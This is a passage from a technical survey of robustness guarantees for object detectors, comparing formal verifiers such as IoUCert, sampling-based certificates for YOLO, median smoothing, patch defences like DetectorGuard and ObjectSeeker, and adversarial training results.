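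Finally, the detector may violate the property being certified even without an attack. Fixed NMS thresholds often remove valid boxes or keep false ones in crowded scenes. If two pedestrians' boxes have an IoU of 0.6, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would remove one of them. No verifier could then certify that both pedestrians are detected, so designers would have to change the detector first.

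## What has formal verification proved about object detectors?

Researchers have proved that some small networks keep a correct box around a single object when every pixel changes slightly. They have proved the same for object detectors with about ten million weights under changes in brightness, contrast and motion blur. Full-size YOLO models have only a statistical guarantee, which covers random noise rather than attacks.

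### Networks that output one box

Two groups independently began to verify object detection in 2024. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, whose project involved Airbus, used bound propagation to find a range for each edge of the predicted box, then calculated the lowest IoU those ranges allow. They later published the method as VerifIoU.

Elboher and colleagues instead added the IoU test to the network as extra layers after the output. These layers carry out the division-free comparison described in the last section. α,β-CROWN can then analyse the detector and the test as one network, and split the problem into cases when its bounds are too loose.

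To rule out a wrong class as well, the program has to show that no alteration moves the box too far or changes the class. It first attacks the network's box and class predictions. If the attacks fail, it tries quick bounds. It then runs the full search on the box and the class in turn, doubling the time limit after each round.

The networks had only two or three convolutional layers, followed by two or three fully connected layers. The mean IoU between predicted and true boxes was 0.86 for the digit detector, 0.73 for the traffic-sign detector and 0.52 for the runway detector. The runway detector was poor even without an attacker, since its mean IoU was barely above the usual threshold of 0.5.

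Inaccurate boxes also limit what a verifier can prove. Elboher and colleagues tested the traffic-sign finder on 100 images with IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. At ε = 0.0001, they proved all 100 images safe at a threshold of 0.5, but only 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is about a fortieth of one brightness step. An attacker can do almost nothing with a change this small, so most of the 45 images that failed at 0.7 probably had a box with an IoU below 0.7 before anyone altered them. At ε = 0.01, 4 images had a counterexample at a threshold of 0.5, 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7.

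Elboher and colleagues also compared their method with several versions of the interval method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, with a limit of five minutes per case:

| Method | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexample | Digits: undecided | Runways: proved | Runways: counterexample | Runways: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 102 | 0 | 578 | 61 | 0 | 659 |
| Intervals with the best IoU limits | 182 | 0 | 498 | 90 | 0 | 630 |
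| Intervals and linear bounds with the best IoU limits | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

They stress that their method decided about 70% more cases than the best interval version. But that lead comes entirely from counterexamples, which the interval methods do not look for. The best interval version proved more cases on both datasets, and it took about a hundredth of a second per case. A proved case can't have a counterexample, so combining its 240 digit proofs with the 240 counterexamples would decide 480 of the 680 digit cases, compared with 423 for Elboher and colleagues alone. (The runway comparison is less exact, because the counts add up to 720 for the interval methods and 680 for the other.)

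The tool that can split cases proved fewer of them. Brückner and colleagues blame loose bounds on the maximum, minimum and division operations in the added layers, although Elboher and colleagues avoid division. The added layers also calculate the intersection and the union separately, which loses the connection between them.

### Reachability and interval methods in 2025

Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza published one of two further methods in 2025. It uses reachability analysis, which calculates the set of all outputs that a set of inputs can produce. They represented the altered images as an ImageStar, which is a central image plus a weighted sum of pattern images, with linear limits on the weights. A convolution is linear, so it transforms the centre and the patterns exactly. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the program must either split the set or replace it with a larger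 one that is easier to describe.

The memory an ImageStar needs depends heavily on the type of alteration. A change in overall brightness needs only one pattern, in which every pixel has the same value. If every pixel can change freely, the ImageStar needs one pattern per input value. For a 128 × 128 colour image, that means 49,152 patterns of 49,152 numbers each, which take up about 10 GB when stored in full as 32-bit numbers.

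In *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, Nirala and Sarkar certified a YOLO runway detector using interval bounds without case-splitting. This is fast, but the method has no further step to narrow the intervals if they are too wide.

Brückner and colleagues say that both methods were tested only on toy models, and that neither supports anchor boxes, predictions at several scales, or the formulas that turn network outputs into boxes. This is a competitor's judgement, but it explains what they set out to add.

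### How IoUCert handles anchors

In an anchor-based detector, the network outputs four offsets for each anchor, and a fixed formula turns them into a box. In SSD, for example, the formulas for the horizontal position and width are

centre = anchor centre + v₁ · o₁ · anchor width,

width = anchor width · e^(v₂ · o₂),

where o₁ and o₂ are offsets and v₁ and v₂ are positive constants. YOLOv3 uses different formulas built from an S-shaped function. A general-purpose verifier would approximate these curves with straight lines and lose precision.

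IoUCert avoids the approximation. Each formula only ever rises as its offset rises, so the lowest and highest offsets give exactly the lowest and highest centre or width. The program then changes coordinates, which means that it writes these limits as conditions on the edges of the box. If a is the left edge and b the right edge, the conditions are

2 · (lowest centre) ≤ a + b ≤ 2 · (highest centre),

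lowest width ≤ b − a ≤ highest width.

Two similar conditions on the top and bottom edges exclude boxes in which both edges have moved inwards as far as they can, because those boxes would be too narrow.

On a graph of b against a, the allowed pairs form a tilted rectangle. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU can occur only at certain points of this graph:

- the 4 corners of the rectangle;
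- the 8 points where its sides, extended if necessary, meet the lines on which a predicted edge coincides with the true one;
- the 1 point where both predicted edges are correct.

That makes 13 points for the horizontal edges and 13 for the vertical ones, or 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The program discards any that break the conditions, calculates the IoU for the rest, and takes the lowest and highest values.

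For the 100-pixel-wide box in the last section's example, the true edges are at 0 and 100, the centre lies between 47 and 53, and the width is between 96 and 104. Nine of the 13 horizontal points satisfy the conditions. One corner, with edges at 5 and 101, gives the lowest IoU when combined with the matching vertical corner.

The limits are exact only for the given offset ranges, which bound propagation may have made too wide.

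### Choosing the boxes that could win

The simplified detector reports only its highest-scoring box, but the verifier computes only a range for each score. It therefore keeps every box whose upper limit is above the highest lower limit. Suppose three boxes have scores of 0.72 to 0.88, 0.60 to 0.76 and 0.30 to 0.65. The highest lower limit is 0.72. The second box could still score highest, since its score may reach 0.76, but the third cannot exceed 0.65, so the verifier discards it.

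IoUCert certifies the image if every remaining box has the right class, a high enough score and a high enough IoU throughout its range. If no remaining box can meet one of these requirements, the image is not robust. Otherwise, the branch-and-bound procedure of Venus, an existing verifier, splits the problem and calculates tighter ranges, which usually leaves fewer boxes that could win.

### What IoUCert proved

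Brückner and colleagues tested an SSD with 11.3 million weights and YOLOv3-tiny networks with 8.7 million. These networks used average pooling instead of max pooling to make the proofs easier, and were trained on LARD, a collection of images that each show one runway from an approaching aircraft. They also tested a smaller YOLOv2 from the verification competition. Each test used 50 images that the detector already handled correctly.

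The table shows some of the results. A brightness change of 0.1 means up to a tenth of the full range, lighter or darker.

| Network and image width | Change | ε | Proved robust | Not robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 pixels | Brightness | 0.01 | 48 | 2 | 29 s |
| | Brightness | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 731 s |
| | Brightness | 0.3 | 9 | 41 | 458 s |
| | Contrast | 0.1 | 42 | 8 | 359 s |
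| YOLOv2, 52 pixels | Brightness | 0.1 | 47 | 3 | 24 s |
| | Brightness | 0.3 | 28 | 22 | 39 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 pixels | Brightness | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 56 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 pixels | Brightness | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 191 s |
| | Brightness | 0.3 | 42 | 8 | 381 s |
| | Horizontal blur | 1.0 | 49 | 1 | 433 s |

The SSD lost the runway in two of the 50 images after a brightness change of less than three steps on the 255-step scale. The larger YOLOv3-tiny was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images (mAP of 98.8% versus 86.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5) but less robust to large changes in brightness.

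These shares are not certified accuracies, because Brückner and colleagues left out images that the detector already got wrong. The sample had only 50 images, so a result of 40 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

Some of the failures at the largest budgets were unavoidable. At a contrast change of 1.0, no network was robust on any image, although the smaller YOLOv3-tiny was robust on 49 of 50 images at 0.8. A change of 1.0 presumably includes removing all contrast, which would leave a uniform image with no visible runway.

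### How little freedom the attacker had

With average pooling, the verifier ran out of time on only three of the 5,600 cases that Brückner and colleagues report for the SSD and the YOLO networks. The best tools in the 2026 competition did far worse on the harder image classifiers. The main reason for the difference is probably that a single number controls each alteration. For brightness, that number is added to every pixel value. For blur, it sets how far the image moves from sharp to fully blurred.

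A proof about brightness rules out very few of the attacks available to PGD, which can change every value independently. A simpler way to check brightness is to run the detector on every shifted image. If an image consists of whole brightness steps, a change of up to 0.1 allows shifts from 25 steps darker to 25 steps lighter, which makes 51 images. Running the detector on all of them would take much less time than the 731 seconds that an average SSD proof took. The proof also covers every fractional shift in between, and the same method could in principle handle alterations with more dimensions, but the experiments do not test whether it would still finish in time.

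### Where the progress came from

The exact IoU limits made little difference to the results, although on the SSD they were more than 50% tighter than those of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues. Brückner and colleagues' verifier performed about as well with the older limits. For the SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, the exact limits reduced the mean time only from 739 to 731 seconds, and the total number of cases from 2,103 to 2,027. In 18 of the 32 tests on the SSD and YOLOv2, the verifier was slightly slower with the exact limits because they take longer to calculate.

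Those 2,027 cases covered 50 images, so each case took about 18 seconds. Most of that time probably went into calculating bounds for 11.3 million weights, which a better geometric method for comparing boxes can't speed up.

Average pooling mattered much more. On the smaller YOLOv3-tiny with average pooling, the verifier proved all 50 images robust to a brightness change of 0.3, but with max pooling it proved only 15 and timed out on 33. The advance over earlier work therefore seems to come mainly from good bounds on the network, a design that keeps those bounds tight, and image changes that vary along a single dimension.

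### The competition's YOLO benchmark

The YOLOv2 in the table comes from a benchmark in the annual verification competition. It is the 52 × 52-pixel network described in the last section, trained on part of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Its designers kept YOLOv2's method of predicting boxes but replaced the large backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller one.

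The competition's properties concern only raw outputs, so a proof might show that a chosen candidate keeps a high score, but not that its box still covers the object or survives NMS. Results on this benchmark therefore measure how well a tool can bound the outputs of a small convolutional network, and are weak evidence about whether the whole detector still finds the object.

Brückner and colleagues used the same network but checked the position, score and class of the winning box. They chose 50 images, each containing a single object, so they did not have to handle objects competing with each other. Their results are not comparable with the competition's, because the two involved proving different properties of the same network.

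### A statistical guarantee for full-size YOLO

To verify larger networks, some researchers have accepted probabilistic guarantees instead of certainty. NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, includes a sampling method for this purpose. Liu and colleagues took a similar approach with the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, leaving the networks unchanged and including NMS.

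Their guarantee is that, with at least 98% confidence, a random perturbation hides the object with a probability of at most 2%. The confidence is below 100% because the program relies on a sample, which could be unrepresentative.

The procedure for one object runs as follows:

1. The program runs the detector on 30,000 randomly altered copies of the image and records how far each output moves from its original value.
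2. It runs 5,000 fresh copies and finds the single factor by which it must scale all the recorded ranges so that they contain the new outputs too.
3. A solver checks whether any outputs within these ranges would make NMS lose the object. If none would, the object is certified.
4. If the solver finds such outputs, the program uses 2,000 more copies to estimate how close the detector really comes to producing them. It removes the part of the range that the detector almost never reaches, and runs the solver once more.

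The single factor in step 2 keeps the number of samples manageable. Suppose three outputs moved by at most 0.02, 0.5 and 3 in step 1, and the fresh copies exceed one of these limits by 10%. The program then widens all three ranges by 10%. Because it chooses only one number, it needs

N ≥ (2/α) · [ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)] + 2

samples, however many outputs the network has. Here α is the permitted failure rate and 1 − β is the confidence. With both α and β at 0.0099, N is about 2,000. Liu and colleagues calculate that choosing a separate limit for each of 25,200 candidate boxes would take about 11.6 million samples for the final 98% guarantee. Their full procedure takes 37,000.

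Step 4 lowers both the guarantee and the confidence from 99% to 98%, but it raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. It helps because the ranges treat every output as independent, so they include many combinations that the network never produces.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 images containing 527 objects from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The perturbations changed each pixel value by a random amount of up to 1/255 or 2/255. The researchers chose such small limits because, with larger ones, a few samples were enough to find a failure. Average running times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics processors.

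They then checked the certificates against a million new random perturbations. At 1/255, the largest YOLO11 detected 390 objects under every perturbation, and the method had certified about 370 of them. The detector missed the other 137 objects at least once, and the method had certified about four of those.

### Are these certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues' method for "unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". Whether the criticism is right depends on which property the certificates cover.

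The four certified objects that the detector missed are counterexamples to the property that no perturbation within the budget hides the object, so the criticism is correct about that property. Liu and colleagues don't claim it, however. They acknowledge that sampling can't give a deterministic guarantee, and describe their aim as robustness to disturbances such as sensor noise rather than to attacks. A failure rate of 2% allows 20,000 failures in a million samples, so a single failure does not contradict their certificate.

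Brückner and colleagues' remark about small models is harder to assess because they give no example. Liu and colleagues describe a separate version of step 4 for small ReLU networks that uses calculated bounds instead of samples, and they prove that its distance estimate is valid. They report that this version also raised the certified IoU for a six-layer runway finder from Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues.

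Liu and colleagues compared their certified lower limits on IoU with the lowest values that a PGD attack could reach. For the largest YOLO11 at a perturbation size of 1/255, the two differed by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.54 for a simpler sampling method. The researchers treat this gap as a measure of how tight the limits are. But a true worst-case limit can never be higher than the IoU an attack reaches, and many of these limits probably were. The limits are based on random samples, so they stay high if harmful perturbations are rare, whereas PGD searches for those perturbations. An attacker could therefore probably hide many objects that have a certificate.

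Even for harmless noise, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the program sampled. The method works with any distribution that supplies independent samples, but a certificate for uniform noise does not cover rain, glare or a dirty lens. Liu and colleagues also tested 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise limited to one third and two thirds of a brightness step. Every object the method certified in those images passed the random tests.

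At 30 frames a second, a 2% failure rate would allow the detector to miss a certified object about once every 1.7 seconds. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, most of these misses last a single frame, and a car that tracks objects over time can keep following the object through them. But an attacker's alteration can stay in view and hide the object in every frame.

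## What can smoothing and masking guarantee for full-size object detectors?

Researchers can give full-size object detectors guarantees by running them many times on modified copies of each image. Noisy copies protect against faint changes to the whole image, and partly masked copies protect against a patch. Both methods use only the detector's output, so they work on networks of any size, whereas tools such as IoUCert have to trace the network's calculations. The extra runs take a lot of computing power, and most objects still have no guarantee against a patch that an attacker can place anywhere.

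### Medians instead of votes

A smoothed classifier chooses its label by a vote over noisy copies of the image. Voting doesn't work for box coordinates, because a detector rarely predicts exactly the same coordinates for two copies. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore took the median of each coordinate separately over the noisy copies.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has an ℓ2 length of at most r, the median after the attack lies between two percentiles of the values from the original image:

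lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If r is half of σ, these are Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median of 100 pixels over the noisy copies, a 31st percentile of 96 and a 69th percentile of 105. No alteration within the budget can then move the reported edge below 96 or above 105.

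The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the left edge is at or below 105. The answer is yes for 69% of the noisy copies. By the same reasoning as for classifiers, an alteration of length 0.5σ can lower this share to 50% at worst, so the median left edge is still at or below 105.

An average would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift it a long way. If an edge could be anywhere from 0 to 640 and its average was 320, the corresponding limits would be 197 and 443, even if nearly all the noisy copies agreed.

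### Matching boxes between copies

The median of a coordinate is meaningful only if the coordinate describes the same object in every noisy copy of the image. Suppose an image shows three cars, and the detector misses the first one in some copies. The second car's box then comes first in those copies' lists of detections, so the median of the first entry mixes coordinates from two cars.

Chiang and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting the boxes by position and grouping them by class and by cell of a 3 × 3 grid. A missed car then affects only the other cars in its cell. They padded the end of shorter lists with infinite values and treated the class as a fifth coordinate, which has a certificate only if its lower and upper limits are equal. They also placed a denoising network in front of the detector, which itself had never been trained on noisy images.

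With YOLOv3 on COCO, sorting the boxes by position instead of confidence and adding both kinds of group raised certified average precision from 1.2% to 4.2%. With the same sorting and grouping but no denoiser, it was 0.4%.

### How much precision survives

The tests used 5,000 COCO images, with 2,000 noisy copies of each. The attacker could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.36, and the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25, which puts the limits at about the 7th and 93rd percentiles. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5.

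| Object detector | Average precision without smoothing | With smoothing, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Certified precision is low partly because the calculation counts every false box that an attacker might add. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 had a precision of 91.9% on unaltered images but a certified precision of 29.7%. Even without an attack, it found only 20.9% of the objects, and more than half of those (11.4% of all objects) were certified.

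The true robustness may be higher than these figures suggest. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with 20 steps of PGD, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their limits were probably loose. But they used only five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, so a more careful attack might lower recall further.

The budget is also smaller than even the smallest radius (0.5) in the ImageNet results for smoothed classifiers. Smoothing takes a great deal of computation. At 30 frames a second, 2,000 copies per frame means 60,000 detector runs a second for each camera. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, each camera would need 600 processors.

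### DetectorGuard: checking for missed objects

Median smoothing offers no useful protection against patches, because even a small sticker exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.36 many times over. Patch defences instead rely on the attacker controlling only one small region of the image.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, added a second network that looks for objects the detector has missed. Each of its features depends on a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. In a 416 × 416 image, a 32 × 32 patch can therefore affect at most about 64 of the network's 2,304 feature positions. The system works in three steps:

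1. An ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, reports its boxes.
2. The second network classifies small windows of the image and marks the places where it finds an object of any class.
3. The system erases the marks inside the reported boxes. If a large cluster of marks remains, it raises an alert.

If the detector finds an object that the second network misses, the system keeps the detector's box. The second network is much less accurate, so its misses would otherwise remove correct boxes.

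The second network replaces negative evidence for a class with zero, so the most an attacker can do to hide an object is reduce the evidence from the affected features to zero. To certify a pedestrian, the program makes this worst-case change for every possible patch position and checks whether a cluster of marks would remain. If one always would, an attacker can't hide the pedestrian without triggering an alert, unless some reported box covers the marks.

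That exception weakens the guarantee, because the covering box can have the wrong class. If a pedestrian stands in front of a parked car, the car's box may cover all the pedestrian's marks, and the system won't raise an alert even though it hasn't reported the pedestrian.

The defence has little effect on accuracy or speed in ordinary use. With YOLOv4, average precision on KITTI, a dataset of road images for driving research, fell from 93.1% to 92.4%. The whole system took 56 milliseconds per image with two graphics processors, almost the same as the detector alone. But it raised false alerts on 1.7% of unaltered KITTI images, or about one every two seconds at 30 frames a second. A later test with other detectors found false alert rates of 0.1% to 0.2%.

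### ObjectSeeker: hiding the patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a second network. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the complete image. The system doesn't need to be given the patch's size, shape or position.

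Suppose an image is 620 × 620 pixels, so that the lines are 20 pixels apart. A pedestrian stands between 280 and 360 pixels from the left edge, and an attacker has placed a patch between 420 and 482. One of the masked images keeps only the part to the left of pixel 400. It shows the whole pedestrian and none of the patch, so it is the same as it would be without the attack. If the detector finds the pedestrian in this masked image, the attacker cannot change that result by printing something different on the patch.

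To certify the pedestrian, the program repeats this check for every possible patch position. For each position, at least one mask must remove the entire patch and still let the detector find the pedestrian. The result is certain because the argument uses no random sampling.

The argument can fail when the patch is on the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is 200 pixels tall and a patch of 62 × 62 pixels, or 1% of the image, covers the middle of the body. Any vertical line that removes the patch also removes the whole pedestrian. A horizontal line that removes the patch leaves either the top 60 pixels or the bottom 60, and the detector may not recognise a person from the head and shoulders alone. If the pedestrian is further away and only 100 pixels tall, the patch leaves 19 pixels visible above and below it. If no line falls within these strips, every mask that removes the patch also hides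 the pedestrian.

The system also has to combine the boxes from all 121 runs without letting the attacker delete the good ones. It discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the complete image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker can still get a good box discarded by creating a badly placed one, but the badly placed box must cover part of the pedestrian. If the good box covered only the top 30% of the pedestrian (60 of 200 pixels), the box that replaced it would still cover at least 18% of the pedestrian (60% of 30%).

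### Certified recall by patch position

Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with the detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in unaltered images, or 60% on COCO. Certified recall is the share of true objects that have a certificate. A patch counts as distant if it is more than a tenth of the image's width or height away from the object. The table uses the version of ObjectSeeker that ignores classes, because DetectorGuard can't certify classes.

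| Dataset and defence | Average precision, no attack | Distant patch | Nearby patch | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** (undefended: 94.3%) | | | | |
| DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| **COCO** (undefended: 70.3%) | | | | |
| DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
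| **KITTI** (undefended: 93.2%) | | | | |
| DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| ObjectSeeker | 93.0% | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

Requiring the right class lowers ObjectSeeker's certified recall by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column matters most for security because it also applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere. On KITTI's road images, that attacker might be able to hide about nine objects in ten, partly because a patch can completely cover small objects. On COCO, 47% of objects are smaller than the patch.

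The first KITTI figure is higher than the 80% of objects that the detector found without an attack. This is possible because a box on an unaltered image needs an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, but for a certificate any overlap is enough. A "pedestrian" box that covers the entire image would satisfy the certificate without locating the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stricter version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against distant patches. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

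Neither defence guarantees anything about false objects. ObjectSeeker may make them easier to create, because it keeps unmatched boxes from every masked image. An attacker who wants the car to brake needs a false box in only one of the 121 runs.

A second patch makes the problem much harder, because the system has to combine masks in pairs. In a trial with two patches of half the size, certified recall on PASCAL VOC was 51.7% for distant patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are not fully proven, because there are so many possible pairs of patch positions that Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of them, on 200 images.

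At 30 frames a second, 121 runs per frame come to 3,630 runs a second. Xiang and colleagues also tested a faster version with 10 lines in each direction and images reduced to 640 pixels. It took 40 milliseconds per image on eight graphics processors, enough for 25 frames a second. At that rate, a car with six cameras would need 48 such processors. Reducing the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall for distant patches only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but reducing them to 320 pixels lowered it to 41.2%.

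These certificates also depend on the true bounding boxes, so a car on the road can run the same defence but can't tell which of the objects around it would be certified.

### COMMIT: cameras and lidar together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends median smoothing to systems that combine a camera with lidar. The attacker chooses the angle or distance of the car in front rather than altering pixels directly. Such a change can alter much of the image, so an ordinary ℓ2 budget can't cover it.

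They divided the range of angles, from −30° to 30°, into 600 steps of 0.1°. Within each step, the image and the lidar points change only a little. If the image changes by at most Mₓ and the lidar points by at most Mₚ, the combined shift is

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²),

where σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the two sensors. This number replaces r/σ in the percentile formula. For example, if the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the combined shift is 0.5, which gives the 31st and 69th percentiles again. A limit that holds in all 600 steps holds for every angle in the range.

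This reasoning assumes that the change within a step is never larger than the change between its two ends. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption in experiments but did not prove it, so their certificates are weaker than the theorem alone would suggest.

They tested four models in the driving simulator CARLA, using 62 scenes for each type of change. The table shows the share of scenes in which they could guarantee that the model found the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which its 3D box had an IoU above 0.5. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

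| Model | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: found | Turned up to 30°: well placed | 10–15 m away: found | 10–15 m away: well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight a certified detection rate of 100% and a certified IoU of 53.2% under rotation, but these figures come from two different models. FocalsConv was guaranteed to detect the rotated car in every scene but had no guarantee of locating it accurately, while CLOCs had both guarantees in only about half the scenes at best. Using two sensors therefore doesn't ensure robustness. When the distance varied, FocalsConv had no guarantees, while the camera-only MonoCon still had guaranteed detection in 27.4% of scenes.

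The noise itself causes some of the failures. CLOCs found the car at all tested angles up to 20° in every scene without smoothing, but in only half the scenes with it. The lidar model's boxes were certifiably well placed in every scene up to 20°, but its confidence under smoothing was too low for them to count as detections.

The simulated scenes were also easy. All four models had perfect average precision on unaltered scenes, although MonoCon reaches only 19% on the real KITTI benchmark. The camera images measured just 64 × 87 pixels.

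Certifying one scene against rotation takes 600,000 model runs, or about eight hours at 50 milliseconds each. A manufacturer would do this before selling a car, but the car would still have to run the smoothed model on the road. At 30 frames a second, even 100 noisy copies per frame would mean 3,000 runs a second.

### The methods compared

The table includes the sampling method of Liu and colleagues from the last section, which also works on full-size detectors but covers only random noise. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because each method guarantees something different.

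| Method | What it guarantees for a certified object | Attacker | Object detectors tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | The right class and an IoU above 0.5, with high confidence | Any change up to an ℓ2 length of 0.36 | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN | 2,000 runs per image; average precision falls by 17 to 21 points |
| DetectorGuard | A box of any class covers part of the object, or the system raises an alert | One small patch | YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, YOLOR, Mask R-CNN | One extra network; false alerts |
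| ObjectSeeker | A box of the right class covers part of the object | One patch, usually 1% of the image | YOLOR, Mask R-CNN | 121 runs per image; average precision falls by about 1 point or less |
| COMMIT | The car ahead is found, or its 3D box has an IoU above 0.5, with 95% confidence | Turns the car by up to 30° or varies its distance from 10 to 15 m | MonoCon, SECOND, CLOCs, FocalsConv | 500,000 to 600,000 runs per scene in advance |
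| Sampling, Liu and colleagues | Random noise hides the object at most 2% of the time, with 98% confidence | None | YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 | 37,000 altered copies |

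## How much do defences without guarantees protect object detectors?

Adversarial training can raise an object detector's mAP under faint changes to every pixel from almost zero to about 30%, but it considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images. A 2026 defence that keeps changing its own network reduced the success rate of patch attacks on stop signs from 73% to 20%. Such figures come only from tests against particular attacks, and stronger attacks have already overturned some earlier claims. All mAP figures below use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

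### Two losses to attack

A classifier has one loss for the attacker to raise. An object detector's training loss adds two terms for every object, one for the class and one for the position of the box:

L = Σ L_class + Σ L_location.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made an early attempt to train detectors against attacks on both the class loss and the location loss. They found that an attack on either loss also damages the other output, because both outputs use features from the same backbone. However, the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the class loss by 3 and lowers the location loss by 4, the total falls by 1. An attack on the total loss would darken the pixel instead, which improves the class prediction. Training on such images could therefore teach the network less than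 training on images that attack only one loss.

Their method makes two altered copies of each training image, using one step of the fast gradient sign method on each loss. It keeps whichever copy has the higher total loss and trains on that. They tested it with SSD on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8/255:

| Attack used in training | Clean mAP | Under class attack | Under location attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
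| Class loss | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Location loss | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Total loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Harder of the two copies | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Training on the total loss gave the lowest clean mAP, as expected from the conflict between gradients. The 2021 paper *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* addressed this conflict differently, by capping each loss so that neither could dominate and balancing the weights of the classes in an image.

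### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested these methods in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. Earlier evaluations had used PGD with steps as large as the whole budget, which push most pixel values straight to the edge of the allowed range. Li and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, so the attack could refine its result.

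The change completely defeated one defence, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), which adds a component that detects whether an image has been attacked and adapts the network accordingly. Its reported mAP under the class attack on PASCAL VOC was 41.5%. With the shorter steps, Li and colleagues measured 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an ordinary SSD. The added component detected only large perturbations, so an attack using several small steps evaded it.

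The methods based purely on adversarial training kept some robustness, but their special treatment of the two losses no longer made much difference. On Faster R-CNN, Zhang and Wang's method had 18.2% mAP under the class attack, compared with 19.0% for plain training on the total loss. The gradients may well conflict, but avoiding the conflict seems to help little against a strong attack.

### Robust backbones

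The choice of backbone mattered much more. Designers normally train a backbone on ImageNet, then attach the parts that predict boxes and train the whole detector on a smaller dataset. Earlier work had used adversarial training only in the second stage. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. The table gives their results for Faster R-CNN with plain adversarial training on the total loss.

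| Training | Clean mAP | Under class attack | Under location attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| **COCO, ε = 4/255** | | | |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% | 18.6% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone (ResNet-50) | 49.3% | 25.5% | 40.5% |
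| Adversarial, robust backbone (ConvNeXt-T) | 55.4% | 32.4% | 46.4% |

A robust backbone improved both clean and attacked mAP, probably because adversarial training needs many images. PASCAL VOC has only about 16,600 for training, while ImageNet has more than a million. Training ten times longer on the detection images alone did not close the gap.

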